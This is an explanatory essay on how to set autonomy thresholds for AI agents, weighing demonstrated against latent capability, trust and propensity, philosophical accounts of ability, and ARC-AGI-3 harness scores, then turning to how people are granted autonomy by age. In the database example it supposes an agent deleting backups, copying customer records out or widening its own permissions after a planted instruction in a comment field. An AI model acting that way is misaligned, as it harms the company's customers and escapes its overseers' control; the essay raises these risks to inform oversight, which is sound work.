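# Thresholds for AI autonomy: should trust rest on shown or latent capability?

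## Autonomy, trust and the two kinds of capability

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. An agent with access to a mail account can send the email it drafts, whereas a chatbot needs a person to send it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act directly on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. Existing definitions tend to mention autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to finish long, complex tasks, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents that does not adopt any one definition.

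An agent's autonomy is what people permit it to do without human approval, as distinct from what it is able to do. An autonomy threshold is the standard an agent must meet before people grant it a given degree of autonomy. Much of the disagreement about these thresholds is about which evidence should count. Demonstrated capability is what people have seen a system do reliably, in tests or in use. Latent capability is what a system has not shown but could do with better prompts, better tools or more effort, without any change to its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour).

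Some developers already use a threshold for autonomy that rests on demonstrated capability and applies to one class of action at a time. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents may read files and edit the user's own workflow and data directories without asking. They need a person's approval to write anywhere else or to submit any workflow. Before letting an agent resubmit a repaired workflow unattended, the developers would want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

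### Five roles for the user

An AI agent's autonomy can be graded by how much is left for the user to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five roles for the user. The web edition, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates all five with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer are the same in each case.

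- An operator does the planning and most of the work. The user searches for reports and opens the datasets, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code.
- A collaborator shares the plan and the work with the agent. The user edits the plan directly, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and works. The user can pause the agent or ask for changes but may have no means of taking over.
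- An approver deals with the agent only when it cannot go on alone, because it needs a password, say, or a signature on a consequential step. The agent picks the datasets itself and offers a format for the report, which the user accepts or rejects.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent delivers a finished report.

The agent's abilities stay the same from one role to the next, so Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can design autonomy independently of capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Software's agency depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but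 it may run calculations all day without supervision.

This seems right as a claim about what designers are free to do, but it doesn't tell them which level to choose, and capability is relevant to that choice. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy is an example. Evaluators first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it misses a chosen success rate, they add a user as approver, then as consultant, and so on, until the agent reaches the rate. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs to succeed, which depends on how capable the agent is and may differ from the amount of consultation its designers built in.

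Nor do the names of the roles settle how much protection a user provides. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares an agent that earns money entirely on its own with one that needs a simple approval before it can do the same. If users readily give the approval, the two agents carry similar risks. An approver who has stopped reading the requests is, for practical purposes, an observer. (The essay also proposes certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy, a mechanism that belongs with the staged grants of autonomy discussed later.)

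### Trust, and what ability leaves out

When a company stops reviewing an agent's actions, it gives up the chance to catch a bad one before it takes effect. This involves trust, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

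The definition distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees trust him less for it. People also cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a powerful superior would punish any betrayal, because the superior's presence removes most of the risk. Similarly, an owner can get a great deal of useful work from an agent under full review while trusting it very little, because the reviewer can catch its mistakes before they cause harm.

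Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three judgments about the trusted person. Ability is the set of skills that gives that person influence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with technical work but not with opening talks with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person wants to do good to the person relying on them, apart from their own profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person relying on them finds acceptable. The three can vary separately. In the paper's example, an employee considers confiding her mistakes to a possible mentor. A mentor who knows the company very well and has a reputation for honesty might still use what she tells him to benefit the company at her expense if he has no particular attachment to her. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't know whom to tell what could damage her career by accident.

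Capability, whether demonstrated or latent, corresponds only to ability. A record of competent work may provide some evidence about the other two, but a thoroughly competent agent could still be unfit to work alone.

Benevolence and integrity are hard to apply to software. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that others perceive as acting with volition, and it is far from obvious that an AI system has motives at all. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows for this doubt in a similar distinction between competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its job, and alignment trust, the belief that the assistant "and/or its developers" have the right motives. The distinction matters in practice because companies rely on much more than skill when they delegate to people. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous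 AI Agents*, lists professional obligations, supervision, career incentives and the fear of legal consequences among the things that restrain a trusted employee. Agents do not inherently respond to most of these. Shajari concludes that the ability to perform an action and access to the resources it requires are not enough, even together, to justify authority to perform it.

Propensity can largely replace benevolence and integrity in judging whether to trust a system, and it assumes less about the system. A system's propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose, as distinct from what it is able to do. (Mayer and colleagues use "propensity to trust" for a trait of the person who does the trusting.) An evaluator can record how often an agent reports its own mistakes, or exceeds its instructions to finish a task, without deciding whether it has motives. *Capabilities Ain't All You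 Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by gender or age. Its assignments are unfair or inefficient although it is capable of finding the best ones.

They also show why propensities call for a different kind of measurement. In a standard model from test theory, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is

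P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity there can be too much as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

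Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The probability of success peaks in the middle of the range and falls on both sides. For example, suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10 and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

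Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families towards one end or the other of four such scales. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The advantage of combining them was uneven. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that it appeared with the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text; in other settings a given propensity can be irrelevant. The experimenters had also induced the tendencies themselves, which presumably made them easier to detect than a tendency nobody suspects.

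Regulators have adopted the same division. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of systemic risk, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. Offensive cyber skill is listed as a capability, while lawlessness and a lack of reliable performance are listed as propensities. But a track record, meaning a system's observed successes and failures on a stated kind of task, is evidence about both. A success shows that the system could do the task and did it, whereas a failure alone may not reveal whether the capability or the propensity was missing.

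### Harm it could do and work it could do

The question of whether trust should rest on shown or latent capability combines two questions: whether an agent's possible but unseen ability to do harm justifies restricting it, and whether a possible but unseen ability to do good work justifies giving it more freedom.

A cautious manager might restrict an agent because of what it could do wrong and extend its freedom only for what it has already done right. A reasonable argument for this asymmetry is that one use of a harmful ability can do great damage, whereas an agent that works alone has to get its ordinary work right nearly every time. But almost any capable system might have some harmful ability that nobody has seen, so a manager who acts on the bare possibility will always have a reason to restrict it further, and each restriction takes reviewers' time and delays useful work. A critic can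 fairly ask how likely a hidden harmful ability must be before it counts, and why a hidden ability to do good should face a stricter standard of proof.

The ability that makes an agent useful is often the same one that lets it do harm. An agent that can write a script to reorganise thousands of records can save someone a week of tedious work, but it can also write a script that destroys those records. Which of these happens depends on its instructions, the controls around it and its behavioural tendencies. A tendency towards a certain kind of damage hardly matters until the agent is able to do that damage, and then it matters a great deal. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that, for AI systems in general, behavioural tendencies become more important to assess as limits on capability prevent fewer dangerous behaviours.

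### A database and 300 reviewed changes

Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database by adding fields, merging duplicate records and correcting faulty entries. An administrator reviews each change before it takes effect, and she has found no serious errors in the 300 she has reviewed so far. The company asks whether the agent may work without review. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the administrator would go from being an approver to something close to an observer.

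The decision would change how the company relies on the agent, but not the agent itself. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, compares two uses of the same software patch. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent commits it unread, the main concern is how severe a failure would be, because nobody will notice a subtle fault until the software breaks. It also matters more that the agent decides consistently, because it will make its next decision unsupervised.

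A manager who wants to rely on demonstrated capability would first check whether the 300 changes were mostly corrected postcodes or included merges that could have lost an order history. She would also ask how often the administrator fixed something small before approving, and whether the administrator would have noticed a serious error. The manager would then ask whether the record still applies. Shajari describes a trading agent whose developers evaluated it under certain market conditions. A severe disruption can make that evidence inapplicable even though the agent has not changed. For the database, a new model, a new tool or a merger that doubles the number of customers could have the same effect.

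A security officer worried about latent capability would care less about the 300 changes than about what the agent's access makes possible. The officer would ask whether the agent could delete the backups, copy customer records to an outside address or widen its own permissions, and whether somebody could trigger such behaviour by planting an instruction in a customer's comment field. An uneventful record of routine edits may not include any situation in which this behaviour would have appeared.

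The head of operations might care about latent capability for the opposite reason. The administrator has kept the yearly database software upgrade for herself, but the agent may already be able to handle it, perhaps with a better testing tool. He would want to know what the agent could do if allowed to try, and how many hours and how much delay the review adds. He could add that reviewers make mistakes too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when the information is too complicated for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

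All three need to know about the agent's propensities, such as whether it asks or guesses when an instruction is ambiguous, and whether it reports a failed command or looks for a way around the obstacle. The 300 changes all took place under review, so they don't directly show how the agent behaves without it.

Other questions concern the database rather than the agent. In interviews and a follow-up survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners weigh scope, risk, the task and the environment when they decide what to permit. They also care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Here, the administrator would have to find out whether last night's backup would reverse a bad merge, and whether the log would let them trace the damage to the change that caused it.

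## What it means to have a capability that has not been shown

The head of operations in the database example suspects that the agent could already carry out the yearly software upgrade, although it has never attempted one. Whether he is right depends on what "could" means. A capability is latent if the agent has not shown it but its present weights are enough for it, and only attainable if the agent would first need further training or development. The agent's capability for upgrades is therefore latent if all it lacks is a better testing tool, but attainable if its developers would have to train it on thousands of past upgrades.

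Records can establish a demonstrated capability. Claims about latent and attainable capabilities are about what would happen in circumstances that haven't come about. Philosophers have long argued over how to understand such claims, mostly when they are about people.

### Having an ability and using it

In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes two ways of being a potential knower. One person has never studied grammar but belongs to a species that can learn it. Another has learned grammar but is not using it. Both differ from someone who is now recognising a letter as an A. Instruction would have to change the first person before he could do that, whereas the second can do it whenever he wishes, if nothing external prevents him.

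Attainable capability resembles a person's potential to learn grammar, and latent capability resembles the potential of someone who already knows it. The second comparison is imperfect because someone who has learned grammar has usually shown it to a teacher and can use it at will. An AI system may have a latent capability that nobody has ever seen, and using it may require a prompt that nobody has thought of.

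The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) also distinguishes between general and specific abilities, using the example of a well-trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the specific ability only when everything she needs is in place, such as when she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Similarly, if an AI agent knows how to upgrade a database, its owner can take away the specific ability by withholding the server password, but the agent keeps the general ability.

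General abilities also differ in the range of conditions in which a person can exercise them. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a general ability to serve, but a local one. Latent capabilities in AI systems may often be local in this sense, since a system can succeed with one wording of a request and fail with another.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

The best-known attempt to explain ability is the conditional analysis, on which a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This fits many ordinary cases. I can't lift a car, for instance, because it would stay on the ground however hard I tried, and a seated person can stand because she would stand if she tried.

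The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave a well-known counterexample. Someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, is offered a bowl of them. The conditional is true of him, because he would take one if he chose to. But his aversion makes him unable to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one.

The analysis can also fail in the other direction. A good golfer may try to sink an easy putt and miss. It is then false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she is surely able to sink putts like that one. A defender of the analysis can reply that she lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. Romy Jaster's alternative handles the case more directly. On her account, a person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to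 succeed, so a single miss hardly matters.

Ordinary objects raise a similar problem. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, but it will survive the blow if someone has stuffed it with packaging. Philosophers say that the packaging masks the fragility. A glass that would turn into steel just before the blow landed would also survive, which philosophers call finking. In both cases the glass is fragile now, but striking it as a test would suggest that it isn't.

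These cases have fairly close counterparts in AI. A filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs before anyone sees them works like the packaging. A model that will not attempt a task because of its training resembles Lehrer's man with the sweets, and it is hard to say whether such a model can do the task.

### Capability in machine learning models

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI models. They introduce the problem using the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

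Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Kevin can tell forged vases from genuine ones. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so the evaluator should want to see him succeed reliably across a range of vases. If he fails in a dark room, he may still have the ability, because his performance depends on the lighting as well as on his competence. If he judges every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Nor is it evidence if he is only separating battered vases from well-preserved ones and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin call these requirements reliability, competence versus performance, and non-coincidence.

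They suspect that people who work on machine learning usually have a simpler idea in mind, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some conditions. This definition accounts for luck and bad lighting but not coincidence, since Kevin would pass with his memorised labels. So they add a conditional. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across instances of the task: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the model succeeds.

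The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing the model's next word. For convenience, Harding and Sharadin say that a model "tries" to do a task when trying best explains its output, but they don't claim that models have intentions. One behavioural test for trying is to change the input. If the model is trying to do the task, its answer should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same.

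In their example, a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. To find out whether the model can add two-digit numbers, an evaluator would proceed as follows.

1. Decide what counts as success, here giving the correct sum, and generate many pairs of numbers.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Put every pair to the model and record its answers.
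4. Check whether each answer comes from an attempt at addition, and discard those that don't. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer. Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead should not.
5. Look at the answers that remain. If the model reliably gets them right under at least one set of conditions, it can add.

Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The model correctly answers 57 to 23 + 34, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so the evaluator discards the answer. Or suppose the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57. Writing "plus" instead of "+" would probably produce a different number, although the sum is the same, so the evaluator discards that answer too.

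A model can also try and fail. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34 however the question is phrased, and 57 to 24 + 34, its answers are following the numbers, so the errors count against it. (Even then the evaluator should be careful. A model whose answer is always exactly one too low may be adding correctly and then subtracting one.)

### Why a failure may not show inability

Suppose a model is asked 500 times to write a phishing email, a message meant to trick someone into giving away a password, and refuses every time. It gives the same refusal whether the target is a nurse or a banker, so its output isn't directed at the task, and an evaluator following the protocol would discard all 500 results. The refusals are good evidence about the model's propensity but almost none about its capability. If the model had written 500 clumsy emails that would fool nobody, the evaluator would have some evidence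 that the model can't do the task, at least with that prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common method of training models towards outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves intact its ability to do them. The method alters the model little compared with earlier training, further training easily undoes its effects, and suitable prompts can bypass it.

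But if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to produce hate speech, many people would say that it had removed the ability. The conditional might still be true, since the model might well succeed if it tried. This is Lehrer's objection again, and Harding and Sharadin accept that it poses a problem. They suggest borrowing an amendment by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, on which an agent is able to do A if there is some action practically available to it such that it would do A if it tried that action. They propose that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. The amendment then gives the intuitive verdict that the perfectly trained model lacks the ability. In practice, though, an evaluator can't try every prompt, and a model that has never attempted something in testing may attempt it later.

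The protocol's last step has a related weakness. It concludes that a model lacks an ability if there are no conditions in which it succeeds, but evaluators test only some conditions. If five prompts fail, how much that shows about the ability depends on how good the elicitation methods were. Another problem arises when the model tries on only a handful of questions. If it never tries at all, the conditional has no counterexamples, but it would be absurd to credit the model with the ability on that basis. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when the attempts cover a very narrow range, and they suggest that evaluators may need to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

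### Why a success may mislead

Coincidental success is common enough to have fooled researchers. One of Harding and Sharadin's examples is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Other researchers found that three rules of thumb explained much of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples in which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to test its causal reasoning.

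The database agent's 300 reviewed changes could mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent merges two customer records whenever they share an email address. This would work for a long time in a company whose customers are mostly single people. An administrator who approved every merge could reasonably believe that the agent recognises duplicate customers, when it actually recognises duplicate email addresses. She could test this by giving it the records of a married couple who share an email address, which should stay separate, and two records for a customer who has changed her email address, which should be merged.

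She might decide that the difference doesn't matter. If every customer must register with a unique address, matching addresses is a good way to find duplicates. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a generic ability from one that is specific to the setting where people use the model. An auctioneer could sensibly employ Kevin, with his memorised labels, if Kevin had seen every vase in the saleroom before. The auctioneer would need to notice when a new collection arrived, though, because Kevin may not have memorised labels for those vases.

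How reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability also depends on the task. A single correct merge is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to merge records on its own. But for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note that people may be concerned if the model shows them in any situation. Occasional success can therefore be enough to count as a dangerous capability, even if it would be too unreliable to count as a useful one.

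### Where latent capability ends

A better prompt is the easiest case because it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model could already do whatever it does in response. Some prompts make the request clearer. According to Harding and Sharadin, giving a model a few solved examples helps get it to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task. Prompts that contain the answer are harder to judge. If an engineer pastes a complete upgrade script into the prompt and the agent runs it, the agent has shown only that it can run a script. Harding and Sharadin's test helps here, because an agent that can do the upgrade itself should still succeed if the database changes in a way the script was not written to handle.

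Tools make it harder to say what a model is capable of. A model that is hopeless at arithmetic can give correct sums with a calculator, but it seems odd to call arithmetic a latent capability of the model. Yet we say a tennis player can serve even though she needs a racquet, presumably because she does the serving herself, whereas the calculator does the adding for the model. For deciding how much autonomy to grant, though, the relevant thing is the agent, which consists of the model and its tools. An agent with a calculator can do sums, and an agent that could do them if given a calculator has a latent capability. If it can download a calculator itself, it is only a step away from using that capability.

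More computing time also leaves the weights unchanged, so a model that solves a problem in an hour but not in a minute was able to solve it all along. This reasoning needs a limit, however, or it would credit models with abilities they lack. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. Given enough attempts, it would write a flawless upgrade script, even though it has no ability to write one. If an engineer runs a model a million times and picks out the single success, much of the skill is the engineer's. But if the agent can test its own scripts on a copy of the database and recognise the one that works, the search is part of what the agent can do.

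Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Because this changes the model's weights, it is unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one.

Fine-tuning can seem to reveal a capability rather than create one, because it sometimes takes so little training. Suppose an agent refuses every database upgrade. Its developers fine-tune it on forty short examples of an agent accepting a difficult task and starting work, none of which contains anything about upgrades. It then completes several kinds of upgrade without error. These examples could have taught it to accept the task, but hardly how to do it, so most of what it needed must already have been in the weights. Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of inference. If a model learns to do something with very little computing compared with its original training, they regard that as indirect evidence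 that it already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computing required might measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

Yet they treat the fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, with good reason. Fine-tuning a model does not differ in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights, so any line between "light" tuning and real training is a matter of degree. A model might also have all the components of a skill but be unable to combine them under any prompt, as someone might read music and have nimble fingers but be unable to play the piano. Even a short course of training that joined the components would then create an ability that wasn't there before.

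It seems best to keep the strict definition, on which anything that requires new weights is attainable, and to treat successful light fine-tuning as evidence about the model before the change. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the examples could have taught the task. Success after forty examples of accepting work is much stronger evidence about the original agent than success after forty thousand worked upgrades, which supports few conclusions about it. Success after full retraining is even weaker evidence. If retraining merely revealed abilities, almost any large network would have almost every ability that a network of its kind could learn, and describing agents by their abilities would no longer help anyone choose between them.

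How much the distinction matters may depend on the setting. A company that runs an agent on a supplier's servers, with weights that only the supplier can change, can wait until the next version to consider attainable capabilities. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with modest resources can fine-tune them, and an attainable capability may take only an afternoon to add.

### Two scores for one model

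On 3 September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a system has to explore each game, work out its goal and rules, and plan a way to win. Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs compared with human players.

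Both scores involve a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize calls this a harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

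ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row and reaches 80 points at low effort. Effort made hardly any difference to scores with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so little can be concluded from the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%. The run with the higher headline score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

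OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning and condensed history. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and found an even wider gap.

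Which score counts as Astra's capability depends on where the model ends and its scaffold begins. Harding and Sharadin's rule is that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of a model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes a sequence of word fragments and assigns a score to each possible next fragment. They treat everything around that function as background conditions.

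ARC Prize changed how Astra's memory worked between the two runs, so by this rule the memory features belong to the background. The same model played in both harnesses, as Kevin might judge the same vases in a dim room and a bright one. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that the model succeed under some conditions when it tries, and for comparisons between models they recommend finding the conditions that suit each model best. On their account, 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do on these games, and 62.7% is its performance under a handicap.

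This conclusion would be wrong if the Provider Adapter were solving the games itself, as an engineer's script in the prompt can. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, a hand-crafted harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model then scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Responding to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that are open to all of a company's API customers (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Unlike a custom-made harness, retaining a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. Astra also scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, although the organisation acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time because it has to send the games to the companies'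 servers.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. Harding and Sharadin's rule, which counts fixed features of the evaluations as part of the model, gives this view some support. If every evaluator had always tested Astra with the Standard harness, that harness would have been part of the model, and the model's capability would have been 62.7%. If everyone had always used OpenAI's memory features, those would have been part of the model instead. Under this rule, what counts as the model depends on what evaluators happen to vary, and Harding and Sharadin concede that the choice is largely conventional. They also think that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model, but they don't say how complex it must be.

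A better reason to take the lower score seriously is that it may measure something else. With the Standard harness, Astra has to choose what to write down and then play from its own notes. A person who wins at chess may still lose if he has to leave the room after each move and return with only a slip of paper to remind him of his plans. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, should manage the games under these conditions. It says the two harnesses test different things and now reports both results. On this view, 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra's weights are good enough to solve the games, and 62.7% is a measure, perhaps still an underestimate, of how well it solves them while managing its own notes.

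Astra earned both scores without tools such as a code interpreter. ARC Prize also ran it in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no similar tools.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness produced it. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that a newer OpenAI model had reached 100%, and comparing that score with either of Astra's would also require knowing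 its harness.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether Astra would be good at upgrading a database. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. But the size of the gap is relevant to anyone who sets an autonomy threshold. Suppose a company has tested its agent with a bare scaffold and restricted it accordingly. Months later an engineer turns on retained reasoning, perhaps to save money, and doesn't think of it as a change to the agent because the model is the same. The agent's better performance, which had been a latent capability, is now available on every task, under permissions that the company chose for a weaker agent.

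## How people are granted autonomy: by age, by test and by supervised practice

Parents, doctors and licensing authorities were deciding how much people could do unsupervised long before anyone had to decide this about AI agents. They often have to decide before they have seen the person do the task. Usually they wait until the person reaches a certain age, test her, or let her practise under supervision.

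Each method turns a judgment about what someone can do into a decision about what they may do. In *Circumscribed Autonomy*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette calls the ability descriptive autonomy and the permission normative autonomy. The philosopher Joel Anderson compares being autonomous to being able to drive a car, because both are statuses that people claim, dispute and confer on one another. In *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014), he argues that debates about who counts as autonomous are really about which package of thresholds, entitlements and institutions is best. This view is useful here because each of the three methods has its own arrangements for dealing with wrong judgments.

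### Waiting for a birthday

In most countries people legally become adults at 18. Ryan, in *The Law of Emerging Adults*, describes the birthday as a bright line between two quite different legal regimes. Minors live under their parents' control and courts hold them less responsible for what they do, while adults run their own affairs and are responsible for their actions. Countries also set separate ages for particular activities. Swedes can drive at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 20, according to *Taking Risks to Protect Others*, while Americans can drive at 16 to 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21.

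An age limit relies on presumed capacity. The official who registers an 18-year-old to vote doesn't know whether she has good judgment, and relies on the fact that most people have developed enough of it by that age. Age is easy to check and hard to fake, and it leaves officials little room for favouritism. But any age limit will hold back some capable teenagers and let through some adults with poor judgment.

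How well age works as a proxy depends on when the relevant abilities mature, and they mature at different ages. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. To measure cognitive capacity, they tested working memory, asked participants to repeat strings of digits backwards, and counted how many words participants could produce in a minute. To measure psychosocial maturity, they asked how easily participants gave in to their friends and whether they would take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. They also measured it by how quickly participants learned to avoid losing decks in a card game and how long they paused before their first move in a planning puzzle.

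Cognitive capacity rose steeply from the age of 10 and changed little after 16, a pattern that was fairly consistent across countries, with Jordan as the clear exception. Psychosocial maturity was still rising in the twenties, but this pattern varied much more between countries. Maturity levelled off in the twenties in the United States, fell after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and showed no significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya. Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal boundaries, one perhaps at 16 for decisions that people can make calmly and without pressure, and another at 18 or later for decisions that excitement or other people could easily distort.

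This resembles the difference between capability and propensity. A 16-year-old may be as able as an adult to work out that a plan is dangerous but still be more likely to go along with it when her friends are watching.

The plateau at 16 may be less firm than it looks, because Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. *A longitudinal study of adolescent-to-young adult executive function development* (2025) followed 1,093 young people from seven countries, testing them at 10, 14, 17 and 21. It found that average performance on tests of memory, planning and self-control improved into young adulthood. It also found that individuals differed significantly in where they started and how much they improved.

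Since individuals differ this much, authorities might consider measuring maturity directly. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* describes one attempt, in which researchers tested 141 children three times between the ages of 11 and 18. They used tests of self-restraint, risky decisions and emotional processing to estimate a child's age to within about ten months. The index is the difference between this estimate and the child's real age, so it shows whether she is ahead of other children her age, but not how far ahead she would have to be to make a particular decision safely.

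### The girl who wanted to sail round the world

In 2009 Laura Dekker, a 13-year-old Dutch girl, planned to become the youngest person to sail round the world alone. The authorities went to court to stop her, but she eventually set off, and she completed the voyage in January 2012.

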